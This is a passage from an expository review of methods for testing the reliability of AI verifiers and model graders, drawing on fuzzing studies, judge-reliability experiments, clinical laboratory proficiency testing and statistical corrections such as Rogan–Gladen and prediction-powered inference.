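Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find failures. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for mathematics, code and tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software). Each generated answer has a label marking it correct or incorrect, and two versions of a verifier check it. One version has deliberate but realistic bugs, such as taking the first number anywhere in the response as the final answer, and the other is stricter. An answer that the buggy version accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate false positive.

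| Verifier | Wrong answers in each run | Accepted by the buggy version | Accepted by the strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These averages over ten runs do not estimate how bad real verifiers are, because Ray chose both the bugs and the answers that trigger them. The zeros have the same limitation, and Ray states that they apply only to the generated cases. The averages are more useful for identifying which repair fixes which errors. In mathematics, requiring the model to mark its final answer reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 out of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers then removed none, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the remaining 28.

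Ray also ran some of the cases on existing software. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten responses contained the right value but never presented it as the final answer. Whether such a response should count as wrong depends on the contract, and Ray calls the acceptances a mismatch with the experiment's stricter rule. A checker built on SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it parsed only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify.

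A third tool, jsonschema, which checks whether structured data has the required form, also accepted no wrong answers, but this was because it failed to parse any of the 80 cases. Ray therefore reports the share of cases parsed alongside the error rates, as Xin does.

### Mutated outputs in scientific tasks

Exact answers are rare in scientific computing, where a correct program may produce slightly different numbers or describe the same shape with different triangles. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds 3,000 training tasks from 500 existing workflows, such as simulations and data-analysis programs. In each task, an AI agent sees some of a workflow's inputs and outputs and must write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier runs that program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with the original's, allowing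 for harmless differences.

To test the verifier, Li and colleagues altered correct outputs in known ways. They moved numbers to just inside or just outside the permitted tolerance, deformed shapes, and swapped in the output for a different input. They also reran the original workflow with one input replaced by a value from a public example. The result is coherent but ignores part of the question, a mistake an agent could plausibly make.

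The verifier made no errors on 35,873 such cases (7,065 valid and 28,808 invalid). Li and colleagues had used these cases to adjust the tolerances and strengthen the shape comparison, so the perfect score has the same weakness as a measurement of the calibration sample. They then froze the verifier and generated 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks that they had not used to develop the new mutations.

| New cases | Number | Verifier errors |
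|---|---|---|
| Valid data | 376 | 0 |
| Valid shapes | 24 | 6 rejected |
| Invalid data | 752 | 2 accepted |
| Invalid shapes | 48 | 1 accepted |

The verifier was right on 99.25% of the new cases, but it rejected six valid shapes, a quarter of the total. All six were the same surface divided into triangles differently. An average over every kind of output hides this fault, and an agent working on a geometry task would run into it often.

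Li and colleagues also checked whether the constructed verdicts were right. Two people judged 200 of the cases without knowing those verdicts. After settling their differences, they rejected four of the constructed verdicts (2%). The verifier had disagreed with the constructed verdicts on 0.75% of the 1,200 cases, so with a verifier this accurate, mistakes in the constructed verdicts may be as common as the verifier's own. The correct verdict is less certain for an altered simulation output than for a rewritten fraction, because someone has to decide how large a change makes the output scientifically wrong. In two of the three false acceptances, for example, the altered value was still within the verifier's stated tolerance.

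### Edited prose and model graders

No rule of algebra guarantees that an edit to an essay or chat response preserves its meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that uses language models to generate edits for testing graders of such texts. Some edits should leave the score unchanged, such as altering the layout, paraphrasing, or lengthening the response without changing its content. Others make the response break the rubric, so they should reverse the verdict. The software also submits the same response repeatedly to check whether the score is stable.

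Dev and colleagues tested the method on four graders and four benchmarks. GPT-4o mini edited most of the responses, and Gemini 3 Pro checked that the edits had the intended effect. Human reviewers then accepted every edit for three of the benchmarks. The fourth, AgentHarm, consists of long records of an AI agent's actions, and the reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records that the software was supposed to make worse. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the safety training of the model that made the edits. For those 14 records, the correct verdict depends on the reviewers' judgement, so the method loses its main advantage over ordinary labelling.

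No grader was reliable on every test. On AgentHarm, three graders each caught 14 of the 16 planted violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. With so few records, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The other benchmarks had only about ten items per test.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes to layout affect graders more than changes to wording, but their results for school essays, which the graders marked from 1 to 6, support this less well than they suggest. The graders met the target on 35% to 53% of the essays with altered layout and 60% of the paraphrased ones. On the stability test, where the essays were unchanged, they met it on only 37.5%. The graders were so inconsistent on this task that the layout changes cannot explain much of their failure.

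A paraphrase of an essay can keep every idea and still improve the writing. Because the benchmark is meant to measure writing quality, a grader that gives the paraphrase a higher mark could be right. An edit therefore has to preserve whatever the rubric rewards, which is not always the meaning.

Computer code gives a tester more control, because the tester can plant bugs in it. Graders are needed even for Lean, because its proof checker does not check whether a theorem says what its author meant, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes defects in the formal benchmarks themselves. *Certifying the Judge* (Hersch, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing such graders against four conditions. Roughly, identity requires a copy of the reference to score as well as the reference, bug monotonicity requires that planting a bug not raise the score,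 specification monotonicity requires the same of weakening the specification, and stability requires that the score not change when the request is repeated or the instructions are reworded. All four conditions only compare one score with another, so a grader could satisfy them while marking everything too generously.

The related paper *CertJudge* combines the results into a trust index and tests whether the index predicts how well a grader agrees with people. The rank correlation was 0.833 with averaged human labels, and 0.905 and 0.738 with two separate sets of labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that the index and the human labels put the graders in the same order. All three values are consistent with a comparison of only eight graders, so the evidence may be thin. The paper presents them as results on one validation set and does not claim that the index will work elsewhere. If it does,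 a small set of human labels could help to choose among many graders, but the index would still get its meaning from the human labels.

### Two identical answers

A grader can be tested without editing any answers, by giving it the same text twice and asking it to choose the better answer. The only correct verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls any other verdict "dark current", after the faint signal that a light sensor gives in complete darkness.

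An early trial showed that the choice of text matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, judged 120 pairs of identical answers and declared a winner in 80 of them. In all 80, the answers were empty or contained only spaces. It called a tie on all 40 pairs with real text, so the overall rate of 67% doesn't measure how it judges ordinary answers. The evidence is also less varied than the count of 80 suggests, because those pairs came from only two distinct prompts, one with empty answers and one with spaces, each repeated 40 times.

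In the main experiment, Usami and colleagues took 102 items from RewardBench 2, 17 from each domain. Each grader saw a good answer paired with itself, and the same answer paired with a worse one of similar length. Each grader judged the pairs under both neutral and stricter instructions. Usami and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two more graders, including gpt-oss-120b.

| Grader and instructions | Winner declared between identical answers | Better answer chosen | Tie called when one answer was better |
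|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 1 of 204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 67 of 204 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 3 of 204 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 14 of 204 |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | 12 of 204 |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | 15 of 204 |

Qwen2.5 with strict instructions made no errors on the identical-answer test but chose the better answer only 58.8% of the time, mostly because it called so many ties. A grader that always called a tie would also pass the identical-answer test. With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b chose the better answer at the highest rate in the table but failed to meet the standard for identical answers. Usami and colleagues required strong evidence that a grader's error rate on identical answers was below 5%, and gpt-oss-120b's two errors in 102 are compatible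 with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The verdict is indisputable in the test with identical texts, since they must be equally good, but in the other test it depends on which answers RewardBench 2 labels as better. Usami and colleagues left out pairs of differently worded answers that the benchmark treats as equally good, because nobody had independently confirmed that they were equivalent.

They avoided this problem by using small programs. They wrote 96 tasks from eight templates, each with a correct program, a second correct program written differently, and a faulty one. Each task permitted a limited set of inputs, so a computer could run all the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in total. This proved that the two correct programs agreed on all of those inputs and that the faulty one differed on at least one input in each task. Three graders judged every pair of equivalent programs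 a tie, whichever program came first. All three also met the standard for preferring the correct program to the faulty one. The proof covers only these inputs, and the programs were simple, but the experiment shows that a tester can construct two different texts of equal quality without asking anyone's opinion.

### How closely constructed cases resemble real ones

A failure on a constructed case proves that the verifier has a fault if the construction is sound, but a pass shows only that the verifier handles the transformations the tester thought of. In Li and colleagues' first audit, the verifier rejected every conspicuous error. They concluded that such tests "can overstate reliability" and replaced them with subtler changes.

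A subtler constructed error is not always a more realistic one. A number just outside the tolerance is hard for a verifier to judge, but an agent that has misunderstood the task will seldom produce one. An error rate on constructed cases can therefore be higher or lower than the rate on a model's own outputs. For example, a model may rarely write the forms that the checker rejects, so the audit's rejection rates need not be a lower bound on those for real answers. Xin describes them as a lower bound because real answers also differ from the key in other ways.

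A developer can partly correct for this by counting how often the model writes each form. If a share *s* of its correct answers have stray whitespace or punctuation, and the checker accepts all the others, then

false-negative rate = *s* × 37.2%

for the LaTeX configuration of math-verify. This gives about 1.9% if one correct answer in twenty has the problem and 18.6% if half do. The calculation assumes that the model's stray characters resemble the ones in the audit. It also has to be repeated as training changes the way the model writes.

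The same correction is much harder for false positives. A developer can fairly easily list the forms of a correct answer, but an answer can be wrong in any number of ways, and the developer cannot count a kind of error that nobody has thought to construct.

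## Proficiency testing, from laboratories to AI graders

A tester who builds test cases checks one verifier at a time, and only for errors the tester thought of. Medical laboratories have another check, proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and scores each result.

In 1946, the pathologist F. William Sunderman and several colleagues surveyed how accurately laboratories across Pennsylvania made common chemical measurements. He and W. P. Belk published the results in 1947. WSLH Proficiency Testing's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing* traces the survey to an informal exchange of serum samples, which had gone so badly that the state medical society's laboratory committee asked for a wider check.

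The first published surveys, in the United States in the late 1940s and in Britain in the early 1950s, found that results for the same sample differed two- to fourfold between laboratories, according to *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, Marrington and colleagues, 2025). With a fourfold difference, one laboratory could report a blood glucose of 60 mg/dL, which is low, and another 240, which suggests diabetes. Differences in method did not explain the variation, which appeared even with solutions of the pure substance in water. There was almost never evidence of bias, which suggests that the errors fell on both sides of the right value.

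The College of American Pathologists (CAP) then set up a national programme. By 1949 it was sending samples to 650 participants at a time, and about 500 returned results, according to *Seventy-five years of service*. The Pennsylvania survey was also used as evidence in the Senate hearings that led to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967. Most of the countries compared by Buchta and colleagues now require laboratories by law to take part in such schemes. Six of them, including France, Germany and the United States, can make a laboratory's approval or payment depend on it.

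### How a round works

The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets out how to run a proficiency testing scheme, and ISO 13528 sets out the statistics. The organiser prepares a batch of samples and checks that they are uniform and stable, as the producer of a reference material would. Each laboratory receives samples labelled with code numbers, measures them and reports its results by a deadline. In a European round on identifying the small hive beetle, a pest of honeybees, laboratories had 24 days. *Reliability of Morphological and PCR Methods for the Official Diagnosis* explains that they could also answer "inconclusive" rather than guess.

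For a measured quantity, the organiser converts each result *x* into a z-score:

z = (*x* − x_pt) / σ_pt.

Here x_pt is the assigned value, which the organiser treats as correct, and σ_pt is the permitted spread, the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and +2 is satisfactory. A score more than 2 but less than 3 away from zero is questionable, and anything further out is unsatisfactory. If the assigned value is 10.0, the permitted spread is 0.5 and a laboratory reports 11.2, then

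z = (11.2 − 10.0) / 0.5 = 2.4,

which is questionable. A laboratory with no bias, whose results vary by exactly the permitted spread, would score outside ±2 about once in 22 rounds. One questionable score is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Two in a row on the same side are much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce them only about once in 1,000 pairs of rounds.

The assigned value has its own uncertainty, *u*. ISO 13528 lets an organiser ignore it if it is no more than 0.3 of the permitted spread, σ_pt. Otherwise, the organiser can allow for it by dividing by √(σ_pt² + *u*²) rather than σ_pt. If *u* is 0.4 in the example, the score drops from 2.4 to 1.9 and the same result becomes satisfactory.

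The permitted spread should reflect how large an error the users of the results can tolerate. Calculating it from the scatter of the participants' results rewards carelessness, because the same error gets a lower score when the results are more scattered. If the laboratories in the example had scattered by 2.0, the result of 11.2 would have scored only 0.6.

Some schemes set fixed limits instead of using z-scores. In a 2012 round on arsenic in blood, the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, accepted any result within 6 µg/L or 20% of the target, whichever was greater. It judged 92.0% of the results satisfactory. Two of the 20 laboratories had at least two of their five results outside the limits. But the lowest sample contained only 6.9 µg/L, so any result for it from 0.9 to 12.9 µg/L was acceptable.

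A laboratory that scores badly should look for the cause. Westgard's *The Quality of Proficiency Testing* (2008) quotes a CAP study in which laboratory directors reviewed repeated failures. Half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, such as a faulty instrument or method. The directors blamed the format or materials of the survey for only 4.4% of the failures.

Laboratories can fail proficiency tests through reporting mistakes as well as measuring errors. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* analyses 3,807 tests at hospitals in northwest Ethiopia between 2020 and 2022, of which 32.4% failed. The odds of failure were about 7.5 times as high when a laboratory reported a result without the proper unit, and about 7.1 times as high when it had not taken corrective action over poor results.

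### Setting the assigned value

Buchta and colleagues list four ways to set the assigned value. Each has a rough counterpart in the testing of AI graders.

| Source of the assigned value | Counterpart for an AI grader | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A known amount added to the sample | An answer altered in a known way | The sample may not behave like a real one |
| A reference measurement procedure | Running two small programs on every permitted input | Few properties have such a procedure |
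| Agreement among expert laboratories | The majority verdict of a panel of physicians | The experts may share a bias |
| Agreement among all participants | A majority vote among language models | Most participants may share a bias |

A Polish scheme for *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm that people catch from infected meat, puts a known number of larvae in each sample, so the organiser knows the right answers without testing the samples. According to *Results of Proficiency Testing for Trichinella in Poland, 2015–2019*, 365 to 394 laboratories each received four samples, containing zero, one, three and five larvae. Four samples are too few to measure a laboratory's error rate. A laboratory that misses a single larva 20% of the time would still get the one-larva sample right in four rounds out of five.

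Agreement among all participants is the easiest source of an assigned value, since the organiser needs only the results that laboratories already send in. Organisers usually take the median or another robust average, so that an extreme result, such as one with a misplaced decimal point, barely shifts the assigned value. This works well when errors fall on both sides of the true value, as they apparently did in the early surveys.

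It fails when most laboratories share an error. Suppose the true value is 10.0, but eight of ten laboratories use the same faulty kit and read 11.0. The other two correctly read 10.0. The median is 11.0, so with a permitted spread of 0.4, each accurate laboratory scores

z = (10.0 − 11.0) / 0.4 = −2.5.

The accurate laboratories get a questionable score and the eight others get a perfect 0. An accurate laboratory that acted on its score would adjust a correct method until it gave wrong results. The robust average does slightly worse here than the ordinary mean of 10.8, which would have given the accurate laboratories a score of −2.0, just inside the satisfactory range.

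Further analysis of the ten results cannot reveal the error, so the organiser needs a value from another source. New York State's programme for trace elements sent its participants a NIST reference material, goat's blood containing lead, before NIST released it. *Proficiency Testing for Trace Elements in Clinical Matrices* explains that the programme set target values both from selected reference laboratories and by robust statistics, and could then compare those values with an outside standard.

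CAP calls rounds designed to test accuracy as well as agreement "accuracy-based surveys". CLN, a magazine for clinical laboratories, suggests they may become a new model for proficiency testing. Such rounds need commutable samples and an independent assigned value. Buchta and colleagues warn that some organisers may not be able to afford either.

### Announced and disguised samples

A laboratory that knows a sample is a test can give it special care. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, measured how much difference this makes. Certified laboratories received portions of the same blood both openly, in a regular proficiency test, and disguised as samples from ordinary patients. The study covered up to 42 laboratories and 72 batches of blood over two phases. A result was acceptable if it fell within 4 µg/dL or 10% of the target, whichever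 was greater.

The laboratories got 4.5% of the announced samples wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories had significantly different results on the two kinds of sample. Seven laboratories passed overall on the announced samples but would have failed on the disguised ones, where they got less than 80% right.

Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make a special effort on announced samples, but that most of the differences are clinically insignificant and unlikely to change whether a laboratory passes. The last point holds for most laboratories in the study, but the exceptions were seven out of 22, nearly a third. Extra care may not explain the whole gap, because a disguised sample goes through the laboratory's ordinary reception and paperwork, where it can be mislabelled or delayed. But patients' samples go through the same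 steps, so disguised samples are still the better guide to the results patients get.

Parsons and colleagues suggest occasional blind tests as a deterrent. These are harder to organise because somebody outside the laboratory has to help. For *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, a 1977 study of drug testing by LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues, hospital administrators and methadone centre officials passed on prepared urine samples as if they came from patients.

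The difference between announced and routine work also makes it hard to tell whether proficiency testing improves laboratories. Westgard quotes a 2008 report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found no study that "unequivocally demonstrates" a reduction in errors on patients' samples. Scores improve as laboratories gain experience, but the laboratories may only be getting better at the test. Weak laboratories also drop out, which raises the average even if none of the others improve.

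Overall results can also improve while one group of laboratories gets worse. The share of US laboratories with no failures rose from about 88% in 1998 to about 93% in 2003. But among the laboratories that CAP inspects, which are mostly in hospitals, the share with failures rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003.

### The nearest equivalents for AI

Nobody appears to run a comparable scheme for AI graders. An organiser would have to send unlabelled outputs to many developers, let each run its own grader as it normally does, and score the verdicts against assigned values. The comparison of 21 graders by Norman and colleagues is close in scale and scored every grader on the same items. But the researchers ran all the graders themselves with one set of instructions, and the test sets were public. Their results show how the models performed under that set-up, not how well any developer's own grading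 procedure works.

Government institutes have compared evaluators, though not graders in particular. In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore reported a pilot exercise in which they tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The exercise, the first joint one by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented claims when it should have relied on a supplied text. According to the US government's announcement, small differences in method could affect the results. The exercise was meant to develop common methods, so it did not score the institutes as a proficiency test would. Without an assigned value, a difference between two institutes' results does not show which of them is wrong.

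One possible source of such differences is the harness, the software that passes information to a model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Suppose two evaluators give the same model the same puzzles. The first uses the same standard harness for every company's models, and the model solves 60% of the puzzles. The second uses a harness whose memory management suits this model, and the model solves 95%.

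Both of these figures can be correct, because they measure different things, much as two hardness tests can give different numbers for the same steel. But if the evaluators publish them without describing the harness, readers may assume that one evaluator has made a serious mistake. The first figure is better for comparing this model with others, because the harness stays the same. A proficiency test for evaluators would have to specify the harness, or it would penalise them for choosing different ones.

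A grader has a harness too, which includes its instructions, any reference answer and the number of times it judges each output. A developer can easily change these for test items. Suppose a grader errs at random on 10% of its verdicts, and training uses one verdict per output. If the developer runs the grader five times on each announced test item and submits the majority verdict, its error rate on the test falls to about 0.9%. Mixing test items with the grader's ordinary work would prevent this. Grading also takes little compute, so an organiser could send a thousand items instead of four and measure both error rates directly.

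### Majority votes among graders

An organiser who set the assigned values by majority vote among the graders would risk the same error as in the faulty kit example. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compared the majority verdicts of language model panels with the reference labels in five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Graders on the panel | Majority verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
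| LLMBar, following instructions | 5 | 37% |
| Chatbot Arena, people's preferences | 17 | 34% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 17 | 23% |
| LLMEval², choosing the better response | 5 | 21% |
| HaluEval, detecting invented claims | 6 | 19% |

Some of the disagreement in Chatbot Arena may reflect differences in taste, but MMLU questions have definite answers. If 17 graders erred independently and each was wrong on 30% of the items, their majority would be wrong on only about 4%. For the majority to be wrong on 23%, each grader would have to be wrong on about 41%, not much better than tossing a coin. Shared mistakes are a more likely explanation, though some items may also be so hard that most graders get them wrong independently.

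Ba and colleagues call it "correlation collapse" when a panel looks confident because its members share the same bias. They propose a risk score for each verdict, based partly on how uncertain the graders are and how much they disagree. Of the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 6.2% were wrong on MMLU and 19.5% on Chatbot Arena. The score therefore helps to find doubtful verdicts but misses many of them.

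### Repeatability and sensitivity to wording

Between proficiency tests, laboratories check whether their instruments are working through internal quality control, which Buchta and colleagues describe as continuous monitoring to decide whether results are reliable enough to release. For a grader, this means checking that its verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant has changed.

Manufacturers use a related method to test gauges. Several people measure the same parts repeatedly, and an analyst works out how much of the variation comes from the parts, how much from the people and how much from repetition. The same calculation works for essay grading. If the variance is 4.0 from essay quality, 0.6 from differences between graders and 0.4 from repeated scoring by the same grader, then grading accounts for 1.0 of the total variance of 5.0, or 20%.

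Ba and colleagues adapt this method to graders that choose between two answers. Their model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = a·q + b + δ + κ + random variation,

where *p* is the probability that a grader prefers answer A. The term q is the panel's common preference for A, and a is how strongly this grader follows it. The grader's own leaning is b. A change in the conditions, such as swapping the order of the answers, shifts all graders by δ and this one by a further κ.

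Suppose a is 1, q is 0.5 and the other terms are zero. The grader then prefers A with a probability of 62%. If swapping the answers adds a δ of −0.8, the probability falls to 43% and the grader favours B, although neither answer has changed. The model reveals such effects, but q measures only what the panel agrees on, and Ba and colleagues state that it does not measure correctness.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the properties of an exam question from the ability of the students who answer it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to separate the quality of a text from the behaviour of the grader that marks it. They gave each grader the same texts under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms.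 In their model, the probability that a text of quality θ gets a score of at least *k* is

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))).

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring *k* or more, and α measures how sharply the grader distinguishes between texts near that threshold. Suppose the threshold for a 4 is 0.5 and a text has a quality of 1. If α is 2, the text has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If α is 0.5, the chance is 56%, so the score depends more on luck. Each version of the instructions has its own α and thresholds, but the text's quality is the same under every version.

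Choi and colleagues then apply two tests. The first, C_V, measures sensitivity to the wording of the instructions. For each of the four versions of the instructions, they calculate how much quality varies among texts that got the same score. C_V is the standard deviation of these four figures divided by their mean, and should be below 0.1. The second, marginal reliability or ρ, is the share of the variance in the quality estimates that reflects real differences between texts, and should be above 0.7.

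| Grader and criterion | C_V | ρ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance of summaries | 0.05 | 0.92 | Passes both |
| GPT-4o mini, consistency of summaries | 0.92 | 0.88 | Too sensitive to wording |
| Gemini 2.5, consistency of summaries | 0.07 | 0.55 | Estimates too uncertain |
| Qwen3-30B, understandability of dialogues | 0.03 | 0.53 | Estimates too uncertain |

Seven graders marked summaries and dialogues on nine criteria, and about one in six of the 63 grader-criterion pairs passed both tests. A grader that passed on one criterion often failed on another. However, the pass marks are conventions, and a C_V based on four versions is a rough estimate.

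A low ρ can result from the material being graded rather than from the grader. All seven graders had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53 on the understandability of dialogues. If nearly all the dialogues were easy to understand, there was little real difference for any grader to detect.

Both tests measure reliability, not validity, so a grader that always rewards length could pass them. Choi and colleagues compare passing graders with human raters, partly by measuring the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality. That distance ignores which text got which estimate. If people rate three texts −1, 0 and 1 and a grader rates the same texts 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical and the distance is zero, even though the grader ranks the texts in reverse order. Comparing the estimates text by text would reveal the reversal.

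### When the grader changes

When a developer replaces a grader with a newer version, scores may rise because the policy has improved or because the new grader gives higher scores for the same work. To find out which, the developer can have both versions score a fixed set of old outputs, called anchors. The anchors have not changed, so any difference in their scores beyond ordinary random variation comes from the grader. NIST used oyster tissue for a similar purpose, measuring it for 19 years.

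Suppose the old grader gave last month's outputs an average score of 6.4, and the new grader gives this month's outputs an average of 7.2. The anchors averaged 6.0 under the old grader and 6.5 under the new one. The change of grader then accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8 increase, and the policy accounts for the remaining 0.3. This subtraction is correct only if the new grader adds the same amount to every score.

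Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had old and new versions of three open models score a fixed collection of machine-learning research proposals. The collection included 48 anchors, of which 12 had no known flaw, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. The shifts in the table are in standard deviations.

| Change of version | Shift on the anchors | Shift on other proposals | Share of the top 30% replaced | Pairs with tied scores |
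|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Two of the three graders became more lenient, although developers often assume that newer graders are stricter. Gemma's shift on the ordinary proposals was small enough to be chance. A developer who corrected all of Gemma's scores by the shift measured on the anchors would have overcorrected the ordinary proposals by about 0.2 standard deviations.

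Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a grader can change. If every score moves by the same amount, the developer can recalibrate. If the new version weighs the criteria differently, some proposals change rank. No formula based on the old scores can predict which, so the developer has to score everything again. If the new version gives almost everything the same score, the developer should not use it for that task.

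The new Mistral grader had the last of these problems. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its average misleadingly suggested that it was more lenient. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished good anchors from flawed ones. The problem arose when it converted that assessment into a score. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation, and the same version still distinguished good computer code from bad. A grader that works on one task with one set of instructions therefore needs a new check when either changes.

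The change in Qwen's scores between versions was mostly a uniform shift, yet 37% of its top proposals changed. Some top proposals would change even if the same version scored all the proposals twice, so a developer should measure that variation first. Zhang and Yang propose an audit that uses about 200 scores on anchors to check for tied scores, then for changes in order beyond ordinary variation, and finally for a uniform shift. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data. The audit then correctly diagnosed two further version changes, which is encouraging but a limited test.

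Comparing two versions of a grader on anchors shows how it changed, but the developer needs gold labels to know whether it improved. The old Qwen grader had marked sound proposals too low. The gap between average scores for sound and flawed anchors grew from 1.88 standard deviations in the old version to 3.17 in the new one, so at least part of the new version's leniency corrected an old error.

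## Estimating and correcting a grader's errors with few or no trusted labels

Trusted labels take up experts' time, so a developer with 10,000 graded answers may have them for only 200. The grader's pass rate on all 10,000 is precise but probably biased, while the experts' pass rate on the 200 is unbiased but imprecise. Statisticians have several ways to combine the two, and some ways to estimate a grader's error rates with no trusted labels. These methods estimate the average quality of a set of answers, which is a different problem from correcting the rewards a policy receives in training.

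### Correcting a pass rate

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the test's sensitivity and specificity. For a grader, sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts (one minus the false-negative rate), and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects (one minus the false-positive rate). If a share θ of the answers are correct, then

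pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term covers the correct answers that the grader accepts and the second covers the wrong ones. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 50% of the answers. Then θ = 0.3/0.7, so about 43% of the answers are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, about 429 are correct, and the grader accepts 386 of them. It also accepts 114 of the 571 wrong ones, for a total of 500.

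Dividing by J magnifies any mistake in the inputs. If the specificity in this example is off by three percentage points, the estimate moves from 43% to 40% or 45%. A weak grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55 has a J of only 0.1. At a pass rate of 50%, its estimate is 50%, but the same three-point error in specificity moves it to 29% or 62%. An error of that size is normal when a developer measures specificity on 200 wrong answers. When J is 0, the formula gives no estimate.

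*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the corrected estimate has a variance proportional to 1/J² and can have a larger average squared error than the raw pass rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the grader's average verdict on many unlabelled answers and subtracts its average error on a few labelled ones. Suppose experts label 200 answers drawn at random and accept 108 of them, or 54%. The grader wrongly accepts 26 of the same answers and wrongly rejects 8, so it accepts 126, or 63%, which is 9 percentage points too high. If it accepts 62% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, PPI subtracts those 9 points and gives an estimate of 53% for the share experts would accept.

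A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = experts' pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled answers − grader's pass rate on labelled answers).

Plain PPI sets λ to 1, and PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance. When the labels come from the same set of answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction is this formula with λ = 1/J. The table shows each method applied to the example.

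| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 0 | 54.0% | 3.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | 53.3% | 2.7 points |
| PPI | 1 | 53.0% | 2.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.55 | 52.4% | 4.0 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the experts' labels alone. Although the grader's J is fairly good at 0.64, the correction gives too much weight to the chance difference between 62% and 63%. As J falls towards zero, 1/J grows without limit. PPI++ instead chooses a λ that shrinks to zero, so its estimate ends up using only the experts' labels.

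PPI is unbiased only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under study, so each model usually needs new labels. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a developer can measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them, provided both are the same for every model.

### Bias and coverage in practice

Fiedler used simulations to test whether two models can safely share one Rogan–Gladen correction. When the models differed in accuracy by 5 points and the grader's J was only 0.05 higher for one of them, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected estimates had more bias and poorer coverage than the raw pass rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95%.

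Fiedler then compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
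| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

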